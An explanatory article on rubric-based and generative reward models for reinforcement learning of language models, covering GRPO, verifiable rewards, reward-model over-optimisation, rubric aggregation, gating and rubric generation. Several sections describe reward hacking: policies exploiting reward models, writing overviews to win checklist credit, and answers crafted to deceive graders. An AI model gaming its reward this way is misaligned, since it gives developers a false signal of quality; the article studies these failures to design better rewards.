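# Rubric-based and generative reward models for training language models

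## Why some training rewards cannot be computed by a program

Rubric-based and generative reward models score a language model's answers during training. They are used in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a number for each (the reward), and changes so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. A short program can compute the reward for arithmetic or code, but nobody has such a program for medical advice, research reports or short stories. For these tasks, developers now have another language model do the scoring, often against a written list of criteria (a rubric), as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did for its Kimi K2 model in 2025.

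### One prompt, several answers

The model being trained is called the policy. The term comes from older work on control problems and video games, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists three ways this setup is simpler: prompts come from a fixed dataset, an answer does not determine the next prompt, and the reward usually applies to the complete answer rather than to single words.

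To update the policy, the training software computes, for each answer, the parameter change that would make that answer more likely, and multiplies the change by a number for how good the answer was. A positive number makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative number makes it less likely.

"Good" needs a point of comparison, though, because a reward of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the comparison from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. The policy answers the prompt many times, 64 times in that paper, and each answer gets an advantage:

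advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer receives this same advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization, the usual algorithm before GRPO, estimates the baseline with another trained model, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO does not need this extra model. Both algorithms normally add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of an earlier copy, to keep training for reward from changing the policy too much.

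Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the policy samples four answers, one of them right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Now suppose the prompt asks for an essay and a grader gives four samples 0.84, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80. The advantages are the same, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the level and scale of the rewards, leaving only relative differences within the group. Inflating all four essay scores equally therefore has no effect, but a grader that arbitrarily scores one essay slightly higher can change the policy as much as one right answer among three wrong ones. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

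Lambert describes a related bias toward prompts that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The rewards on these prompts have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it produces large advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division, but that weakens the signal from hard prompts on which only one or two attempts succeed.

### Where a program can do the scoring

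In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards come from a verifier, a program that checks answers by rule. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) defines RLVR as training with signals that can be checked automatically instead of models of human preference, and calls it a leading way to improve performance in maths and code.

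*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how simple a program that computes rewards can be. The model must put its final answer to a maths problem in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the known answer. An equally weighted format reward is given for putting the reasoning between designated tags. For code, the verifier is a set of unit tests. If the prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list, the program runs the function on a few lists with known medians, including one of even length and one with repeated values, and gives the reward only if every result is right.

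Verifiers are appealing because they are hard to fool. DeepSeek's developers kept neural reward models out of the reasoning tasks because they had observed policies exploiting such models during large-scale training. However, they still needed reward models for other tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a final phase of the same project in which preference-based reward models score helpfulness and safety while rules continue to score reasoning.

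Verifiers have limits even on math problems. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe that brought RLVR to general assistant models, reports that the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0 to 43.7 on the harder MATH competition problems. But average scores dropped sharply when the policy drifted far from its starting point, even though a program still computed the reward. *Tulu 3* also reports that models often wrote their MATH answers in the wrong format, and that trying three ways of extracting the answer instead of one sometimes raised the score by up to 10 points. A naive string match therefore rejects some right answers even when a problem has exactly one right answer.

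### A medical question and a research report

A patient might write that her doctor has prescribed iron tablets and ask what to expect. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations, uses nearly this case in its grading instructions, which *MEDIC* (2024) reproduces. The criterion requires the answer to state that oral iron can upset the stomach and gut, and gives nausea, vomiting and constipation as examples. An answer that mentions only cramps meets the criterion, but a program that searched for the three listed words would fail it. The same program would pass an answer claiming that iron tablets never cause nausea. A developer could add rules for synonyms, negations and hedged statements, but patients' questions have a vast number of good answers, and each new rule creates new exceptions.

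Some answers also have to be judged on several qualities at once. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which contain 48,562 distinct criteria on accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction following. Each criterion carries positive or negative points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). An answer about iron tablets can be right in every sentence and still leave out when to call the doctor, or bury that advice under technical detail. Somebody has to notice the omission and decide how much it weighs against the accuracy.

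A research report is even harder for a program to score. Suppose the prompt asks whether congestion charges have reduced traffic in European cities. A program can count the words, check for the required headings and confirm that every link opens, but it can't tell whether a cited study supports the sentence it follows, or whether the report has left out the strongest contrary evidence. If the report credits a charge with a fall in traffic that a study measured during a lockdown, the sentence looks just like a correct one, and finding the mistake requires reading the study. Nor can a program score the report by matching its text to a reference report, because two excellent reports on the question could have hardly a sentence in common.

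BLEU and ROUGE, two long-established metrics, score a text automatically by counting the words it shares with a reference text. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs-as-Judges* that these metrics often miss fluency, logical coherence and creativity. Wolfe's more basic objection, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, is that an answer to an open-ended task can be far from the chosen reference without being bad.

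### The older remedy: a model of human preference

Before RLVR, most reinforcement learning on language models used human feedback. Annotators compared answers to the same prompt, and developers trained a scalar reward model on the comparisons. A scalar reward model is a language model with a small extra layer, and it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number instead of text.

The usual training method rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a positive strength p, and that answer A beats answer B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as exp(r), where r is the score that the reward model assigns, gives

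P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the annotators' choices. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, according to Lambert, and the reward model learned from all the pairs in each ranking.

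A reward model trained on human preferences can cover any task on which people can state a preference, but it reduces everything an annotator noticed, from a factual error to a pleasant tone, to a single number. A developer who sees a score of 2.3 cannot tell which qualities produced it. Wolfe adds that the model may learn to reward incidental features such as length and formatting, and that changing the standard, for example by adding a safety rule, requires new or revised preference data.

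### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

A more serious weakness appears only when a policy trains against the reward model for long enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human annotators would have cost too much, so they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to supply the "gold" score instead. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

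The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning the curve followed

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each setup. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and every step of training beyond that point makes the answers worse by the gold standard. Larger proxies and more preference data helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A KL penalty, the customary safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping early: it did not buy a better gold score at any given distance, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

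The paper argues that ordinary noise cannot fully explain the fall in the measured gold score. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent random noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise that happens to raise the score. True quality then improves by less than the proxy score suggests, but under fairly mild assumptions it still improves. Because the gold score fell, either the noise was of a more unusual kind or the policy had found answers on which the proxy was systematically wrong.

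The experiment compares two reward models and doesn't measure how closely the gold model matches real people's judgments. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that nearly the same curve fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

Reward hacking is a rise in the training reward without a gain in the quality that developers wanted the reward to measure. Over-optimisation is the narrower case in which that quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly means less true reward, but treats the two terms as equivalent. Developers cannot detect either problem from the training curve alone, because the curve rises whether or not quality improves.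 They need a separate measure of quality that was not used in training.

### Criteria in writing, verdicts in words

Developers have since made two changes to the scalar reward model, which are often confused. One is to write the criteria down. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric to educational measurement and defines it as a structured set of explicit criteria, split into independent items that a grader can check one by one. The other change is to have the grader give its verdict as text. A language model that does this is called a generative reward model, or a judge. It usually writes out some reasoning before the verdict, and the training software extracts the grade from the text.

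Rubrics and generative reward models can be used separately. A program can check a rubric criterion such as "The answer has fewer than 300 words", and Wolfe points out that RLVR amounts to a rubric with one item, a deterministic check. A judge model can also compare two answers and explain its choice without a rubric, given only a general instruction to pick the more helpful one. HealthBench combines the two by having the judge write an explanation for every criterion and then mark the criterion as met or not met.

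Rubrics and generative reward models also solve different problems. Developers can change a rubric's written criteria overnight without collecting new annotations, and the criteria show what the score measures. A generative reward model's written verdict gives developers some reasoning to inspect when a grade looks odd, though a wrong grade may still come with a fluent explanation.

Both ideas are older than their present use. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a language model apply a list of written principles, in place of human labels for each new safety rule. MT-Bench, a 2023 evaluation of chat assistants, popularized the use of a language model as judge. Its prompt, which Lambert reprints, shows the judge a question and two answers, tells it to ignore their order and length, and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. This is pairwise grading, whereas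 HealthBench's judge grades pointwise, one answer at a time. Chen and colleagues say rubrics were mainly used for evaluation up to 2023, which fits MT-Bench better than Constitutional AI, because the latter already used its principles in training.

No single paper marks the move to rubrics. According to Wolfe, the instructions to judges grew more detailed until some benchmarks had a separate list of criteria for every prompt. Such a judge's mistakes do more harm when its grades are used as the training reward, because the update makes the wrongly rewarded answer more likely the next time, whereas a wrong grade in an evaluation only distorts one model's score.

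## Turning a rubric into a reward

GRPO needs one number for each answer, but a judge using a rubric produces a list of verdicts. The usual way to combine them is to take a weighted average. Small choices in this simple calculation determine which answers the policy learns to repeat.

### From verdicts to one number

Every criterion for a prompt carries a weight w. A positive weight marks something a good answer contains, and a negative weight marks a fault. The policy samples several answers, and for each answer the judge decides which criteria are met. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the answer has the fault. The reward is

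R = (sum of w over met positive criteria + sum of |w| over avoided negative criteria) / sum of |w| over all criteria

R always lies between 0 and 1, so rewards are on the same scale whether a prompt has four criteria or twenty. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses this form as its baseline and counts an avoided pitfall as a satisfied criterion.

Suppose a prompt describes a patient's symptoms and asks what is wrong and what to do next. The rubric gives 5 points for the correct diagnosis, 3 for naming the right follow-up test and 1 for a headed list. It gives −3 for recommending a contraindicated drug, meaning one that could harm this patient. The weights add up to 12 in absolute value. The policy samples four answers:

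| Answer | Diagnosis (5) | Test (3) | List (1) | Harmful drug (−3) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | avoided | 8/12 = 0.667 | +0.16 |
| B | no | yes | yes | avoided | 7/12 = 0.583 | −0.16 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | avoided | 12/12 = 1.0 | +1.41 |
| D | no | no | no | avoided | 3/12 = 0.25 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 0.625, so training reinforces A slightly and discourages B slightly. B's wrong diagnosis lowers its reward only a little, and B falls below the mean only because the group includes C. With only A, B and D, the mean would be 0.5, and the update would make B's wrong diagnosis more likely.

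The drug criterion does not affect this update. All four answers avoid the drug, so each gets the same 3 points, which cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Such ties are common. In the groups Yazdani and colleagues examined, 52 to 81 per cent of criteria received the same verdict for every answer.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, handles penalties differently. It subtracts them from the points earned, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The four answers then score 5/9, 4/9, 1 and 0. Their advantages do not change, because both scores are linear functions of the same point total and GRPO removes the effect of shifting or rescaling the scores. The two formulas give different advantages only when clipping takes effect. An answer that only recommends the harmful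 drug has −3 points, which clipping raises to 0, the same score as the useless but harmless D. Under the first formula, that answer scores 0 and D scores 0.25.

RLVR is the case where the rubric has a single criterion, with weight 1, and a program checks it, so R is either 1 or 0. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this formally. The same training code can therefore handle both rubric tasks and RLVR tasks.

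Scoring answers on several criteria instead of one makes it less likely that every answer in a group gets the same reward, which would leave the policy nothing to learn from. If the policy succeeds with probability p and samples G answers, a pass-or-fail reward is the same for the whole group with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and G = 8, that is 43 per cent. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a small model that rewrites search queries. Rewards varied within only 6.5 per cent of groups when the reward was binary, and within 44 per cent when a graded reward combined a four-criterion rubric with a score for the documents retrieved. Part of that increase therefore came from the retrieval score, which involves no judge.

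### Rubrics against an overall rating

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether rubric-based rewards train a better model than a judge's overall rating. Their paper appeared in July 2025 and at the ICLR conference in 2026. They assembled two training sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one medical and one scientific. For each prompt, a language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) wrote a rubric using a reference answer. The rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average.

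Each criterion belongs to one of four categories, and the researchers set each category's weight by hand. Essential criteria (1.0) cover facts and safety checks without which the answer is invalid, important criteria (0.7) cover key reasoning and completeness, optional criteria (0.3) cover helpful extras, and pitfall criteria (0.9) cover common mistakes. The researchers describe the pitfall criteria as positively phrased, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns credit by satisfying them and no weight has to be negative.

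The sign of a pitfall's weight is easy to get wrong. Two of the pitfalls printed in the paper have a weight of −1, but they need opposite signs. Meeting the medical one, "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", makes an answer worse. The chemistry one requires that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility, so an answer that meets it is better.

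The team compared two ways of turning criteria into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion and the formula adds them up. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, with its category labels, and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. The policy, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, answered each prompt 16 times, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. GRPO training ran for 300 steps.

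There were three main points of comparison:

- Direct-Likert, in which the same judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric.
- Reference-Likert, in which the judge rates the answer against the reference answer.
- A predefined rubric of four general criteria, such as concision and factual correctness, with equal weights for every prompt.

Implicit aggregation did best overall. Its relative gains over Direct-Likert were up to 31 per cent in HealthBench score and up to 7 per cent in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its lead over Reference-Likert was small. The predefined rubric did worse than the prompt-specific ones. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the predefined rubric missing each prompt's requirements and typical errors. They found the explicit sum easier to interpret but brittle, because fixed weights are hard to tune.

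GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the finished models on HealthBench, which itself consists of rubrics. Some of the gain could therefore come from the policy learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond questions have known answers, so the gain there is better evidence that the policy learned something more general, though that gain is much smaller.

A smaller experiment helps to separate the value of the rubric from the value of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

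| What the training reward drew on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating only | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric alone and a reference answer alone each add about 8 points, and a rubric written from a reference answer adds 12. So the rubric does contribute something, but the paper overstates its case in saying that even its weakest rubric method significantly surpasses Reference-Likert, since the difference is 0.3 points. The o3-mini rubrics written with references score 35.9 per cent here and 37.2 per cent in another of the paper's comparisons, in what looks like the same configuration, so I would not read much into gaps of a point or two, including the one between physicians and models.

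The other comparison gives little support for spending time on weights. Rubrics with only the essential criteria scored 34.9 per cent, and the full rubrics scored 37.2. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2, and removing the category labels raised it to 38.8. A broader set of criteria seems to have helped, but the labels and the pitfalls did not visibly help. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls added little because models are poor at anticipating the mistakes a policy will make. The mixed phrasing of the pitfalls may be another reason.

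### Checklists against reward models

None of those baselines was a scalar reward model, the method that rubrics are supposed to replace. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison in the same month.

They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write a checklist for each. Every item is a yes-or-no question with an importance weight from 0 to 100. The same model then judged each answer, scoring it from 0 to 100 on each item. Because single scores are noisy, they averaged 25 samples. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times, they averaged the program's result, 0 or 100, with the judge's score. An answer that fails the program's check can therefore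 still get up to half the credit for that item if the judge mistakenly scores it highly.

The researchers used the weighted score to choose the preferred answer in each pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), not as a reward for GRPO. They sampled two answers to each instruction and kept the 40 per cent of pairs that differed most on at least one item. DPO then trained the policy to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without sampling new answers during training. Because DPO uses only the order of the two scores, the experiment tests whether checklists are a better way to choose the preferred answer, but not whether their scores stay reliable as a policy optimises against them.

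For comparison, the team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on pairs chosen by two highly ranked reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and by the same judge without a checklist. Two of the five benchmarks show the pattern. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, and its column below gives the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction under strict marking. InFoBench reports the share of requirements met.

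| Who chose the preferred answer | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| Judge with a checklist, plus programs | 72.6 | 84.1 |

The title claims more than these numbers support. Checklists barely changed the strict IFEval score, and they beat ArmoRM on InFoBench by only 0.6 points. On AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation, Skywork beat the checklists by a large margin, as Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge. The better argument for checklists is that they were the only method that improved the model on all five benchmarks, whereas both reward models made it worse at following instructions that can be checked exactly. Checklists and programs also improved on the judge alone. With the same 72-billion-parameter model choosing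 the pairs, adding them raised the InFoBench score by 8 points.

In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. To fix this, the team gave every checklist a maximum-weight item that requires the answer to address the request directly and in a fitting tone.

### When different answers get the same total

A weighted sum does not record which criteria an answer met. Consider two more answers to the medical prompt. Answer E gives the right diagnosis in a headed list but recommends the harmful drug, so it scores 5 + 1 = 6 points. Answer F misses the diagnosis but names the right test and avoids the drug, so it scores 3 + 3 = 6 points. Both get a reward of 0.5, and GRPO gives them the same advantage, though hardly any doctor would call them equally good.

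Yazdani and colleagues also object that a criterion's weight expresses how much it ought to count, which can differ from how well it separates good answers from bad ones. Their alternative, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability from which questions the student got right.

The model assumes that each answer has a single underlying quality z. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and an answer meets the criterion with probability

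P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. An answer whose quality equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of meeting the criterion, and a larger a makes the curve steeper, so that the verdict depends more sharply on quality. The reward is the value of z that maximises

sum of log P over met criteria + sum of log(1 − P) over unmet criteria − z²/(2σ²)

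The last term is a prior with variance σ² that pulls the estimate towards zero. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training keeps fitting it to the judge's latest verdicts as the policy improves.

Suppose two criteria carry equal points, both with a = 1, and their difficulties are 0 and 1. A weighted sum gives the same reward to an answer that meets only the easier criterion and an answer that meets only the harder one. With σ = 1, the new method gives them rewards of about 0.25 and 0.30 respectively. Surprising verdicts move the estimate most. If an answer of a given quality has a 10 per cent chance of meeting a criterion, success raises the estimate nine times as strongly as failure lowers it. If the chance is 90 per cent, failure has nine times as strong an effect as success.

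The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of prompts, with GPT-5.5 as judge. GRPO on the weighted sum produced a policy that met 73.4 per cent of criteria on average, and the new reward raised this by 1.7 points. The gains were mostly larger on criteria that the starting model often failed. However, each condition had only one training run, and the new reward scored 0.2 points below the weighted sum on Qwen3.5-2B and only 0.1 above it on Llama-3.1-8B. There is good evidence that the method separates tied answers, but only weak evidence so far that this makes a better policy.

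The method also assumes that all criteria reflect one shared quality, which is doubtful for a rubric that rewards both medical accuracy and a headed list. The reward no longer uses the assigned points, so if doctors gave the diagnosis five times the weight of the list because it matters more to the patient, that judgement is lost. A difficult formatting requirement could then outweigh a medically important one.

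Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, worry about a different loss. A judge that scores criteria one at a time may miss how the parts of an answer work together. An answer could name the right diagnosis in its opening and cast doubt on it at the end, and still pass the diagnosis criterion. Their reward adds a separate overall score:

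R = (rubric score + program score + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

The rubric score gives half credit for partly met criteria, and the program score is the share of hard constraints, such as length limits, that the answer passes. If there are no such constraints, the formula omits the program score and divides by 1 + α. With α = 1, a word limit that is the only hard constraint counts for a third of the reward, however many criteria the rubric has.

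On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a grader ranks good answers above bad ones, the combination raised the score of the judge Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 80.0 to 85.1. Training Qwen3-4B on the combination raised its average over five benchmarks from 51.4 to 60.1. The baseline for that gain is the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much better the combination is than the rubric alone.

### Programs for the checkable criteria, gates for the essential ones

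A weighted sum also lets minor strengths offset a fatal error. One of the medical prompts from Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, one for applying the formula and one for recommending 150. An answer that applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly and recommends the full 780 meets one essential and one important criterion. Under the hand-set weights, it gets 1.7 of 5.3 points, a reward of 0.32, even though its dose is more than five times the recommended one.

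Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, prevent this with a gate. An answer's whole reward is zero if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them. Otherwise, its reward is the weighted sum. Their work at Huawei concerns models that answer questions about images, but the rule applies to any rubric.

In the earlier example, suppose that getting the diagnosis right and avoiding the drug are essential. A still scores 0.667 and C still scores 1.0, but B and D drop to 0. The mean falls to 0.417, and the advantages become +0.58 for A, +1.35 for C and −0.96 for B and D. B no longer gets credit for its test and its tidy list. Any response with a wrong diagnosis now scores 0, so it can never beat one with the right diagnosis and can tie only with one that includes the harmful drug.

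Giving zero reward to any answer that misses an essential criterion discards the graded signal that made rubrics attractive. If every attempt at a hard prompt misses the diagnosis, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if some attempts came much closer than others. Yu and colleagues keep only training prompts on which at least one of eight trial answers gets no credit on an essential criterion. This removes prompts the model has already mastered but keeps those it always fails.

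Their other change is to split the grading between a program and a judge model. A program can check about 61 per cent of the criteria in their grader's training data, such as those about a time, a number or a position in an image. For these, a language model only extracts the relevant value from the policy's answer, and the program compares it with the target. The extractor never sees the target, because it might copy the target instead of reading the answer. The judge scores the remaining criteria 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither the judge nor the extractor sees the image, because a model that can work out the solution itself may attribute that solution to the answer.

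The team tested these precautions on 1,000 deliberately bad answers and counted false positives, that is, criteria the grader marked as met although they were not. The table gives the rates for two of the four kinds of bad answer, those with no final answer and those written to deceive the grader:

| Grading set-up | No final answer | Written to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor and program, target hidden | 11.5% | 18.0% |
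| Extractor and program, target visible | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program | 15.1% | 21.2% |

On ordinary answers, all three set-ups were about 95 per cent accurate, so a developer who tested only on those would have seen no reason to prefer one. The precautions help, but they leave many errors. The program is exact, but a language model still chooses what the program checks. Among the answers written to deceive, the false positive rate was higher for the criteria that went through the extractor (21.4 per cent) than for those that went to the judge (13.7 per cent).

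As a training reward, the full method beat RLVR on the average of 15 benchmarks for each of three training sets: 77.7 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4, and 78.2 against 77.4. The starting model scored 73.5. For both methods, the researchers report the checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks, which inflates both sets of scores. The results also don't show how much the gate contributed, because the comparison was with RLVR rather than a plain weighted sum.

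### The cost in judge calls

If every criterion gets its own call, the number of calls is prompts × answers per prompt × criteria × judges. The medical example needs 4 × 4 = 16 calls for a single prompt. With 16 answers and 7.5 criteria, as in the Scale AI experiments, explicit aggregation needs about 120 calls per prompt, while implicit aggregation needs 16. Viswanathan and colleagues sampled 25 scores per item, so judging two answers against a ten-item checklist would take 500 scores. They name the judge as the computational bottleneck of their method.

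The evidence is mixed on whether grading each criterion in a separate call is worthwhile. Rao and Callison-Burch do this to keep a good impression on one criterion from affecting the judgment of another, and to let developers see which criteria the judge gets wrong. But in the Scale AI experiments, a single overall rating required fewer calls and worked better.

Small training runs cost little with a cheap judge. Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 320 instruction-following prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers, and 50 training steps cost about $12 in judge fees. At 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, that comes to roughly 95,000 verdicts, at about a hundredth of a cent each.

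The benefit was modest too. On 81 validation prompts, the mean rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers with full marks from 21 to 30. But the researchers had used those same prompts to pick the best of ten checkpoints, and the training score declined in the last two passes through the data. When they sampled fresh answers and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain shrank to 0.023, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The run shows that anyone can afford to try the method, but it is weak evidence that the policy improved.

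Judging takes time as well as money in larger runs. Yazdani and colleagues used 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, so a ten-criterion rubric would require 2,560 verdicts before each update. Judging was the longest stage of a training step in every condition they measured. Their model of difficulty and discrimination offers a way to reduce this work. After each round of verdicts, the software estimates the quality of the answers, then sends the judge the criterion whose verdict should add the most information. Criteria that nearly all answers will pass, or nearly all will fail, come last.

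Judging only half the criteria cut judging time by about 49 per cent and shortened the whole training step by 24 to 29 per cent on the medical and science prompts. The resulting policy scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with every criterion judged. The same method had scored 1.2 points above ordinary GRPO when every criterion was judged, so judging only half removed nearly all of the improvement.

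## Where the criteria come from

The formulas that turn verdicts into a reward depend on having a good rubric. A training run may need one for each of several thousand prompts. How developers get these rubrics affects the judge's accuracy as well as the cost, and a bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all.

### Criteria written by experts

Physicians wrote the criteria for the 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). They wrote an average of nearly ten distinct criteria per conversation and about 185 per physician. The conversations cover seven themes, and 1,000 of them form a separate hard subset.

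Writing criteria for each prompt takes far more work than writing one general list, but the extra detail seems to help. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written rubrics at several levels of detail by checking how often each kind gave a higher score to a good human-written answer than to a bad one generated for the test. The rubrics written for each query were consistently the most accurate.

Few developers can hire hundreds of doctors to write rubrics, but a model may be able to write them instead. In the Scale AI experiments, rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer trained the policy about as well as rubrics written by physicians.

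### Criteria written by a model

The cheapest method is to show a language model the prompt and ask for a rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested this at Meta by having a judge pick the better of two answers. They used 350 answer pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and 10,200 pairs from PPE, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. The table shows how often the judge was right, in per cent:

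| Rubric given to the judge | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written from the prompt and eight sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Full method (below) | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's JudgeBench score by nearly 13 points, to below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Ties may explain part of the drop, since adding up yes-or-no verdicts produces ties more often than choosing directly does. Showing the rubric writer some sample answers raised GPT-4o's JudgeBench score to 11 points above the no-rubric baseline, but the scores in the other three columns stayed slightly below their baselines.

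Other evidence is more favourable to simple rubrics. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judge answer pairs with and without rubrics generated by GPT-4.1-mini. The rubrics raised its average accuracy from 64.9 to 71.3 per cent and helped on nine of ten tests. The largest gain, from 13.2 to 42.5 per cent, was on a test of following precise instructions.

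The kind of task may explain the difference. A prompt that asks for three paragraphs without the word "very" already contains its criteria, but a maths problem does not. A rubric writer that has not solved the problem can only list general criteria, such as showing each step, which a wrong answer can satisfy as easily as a right one.

Shen and colleagues derive their remedy from a bound on the judge's error. Each criterion k votes for one of the two answers. Its edge μ measures how far its votes lean towards the better answer on average: zero for a coin flip, and negative if it tends to favour the worse one. The weighted vote picks the wrong answer with probability at most exp(−S/2), where

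S = (sum of w × μ over all criteria)² / variance of the noise in the weighted vote

If two criteria have equal weights, the same edge μ, the same noise variance σ² and a correlation ρ between their noise, then S = 2μ² / (σ²(1 + ρ)). This is twice the value for one criterion when their noise is independent (ρ = 0), but the second criterion adds nothing when they always err together (ρ = 1). A criterion with a negative edge lowers the numerator and can make the judge worse than it was without that criterion.

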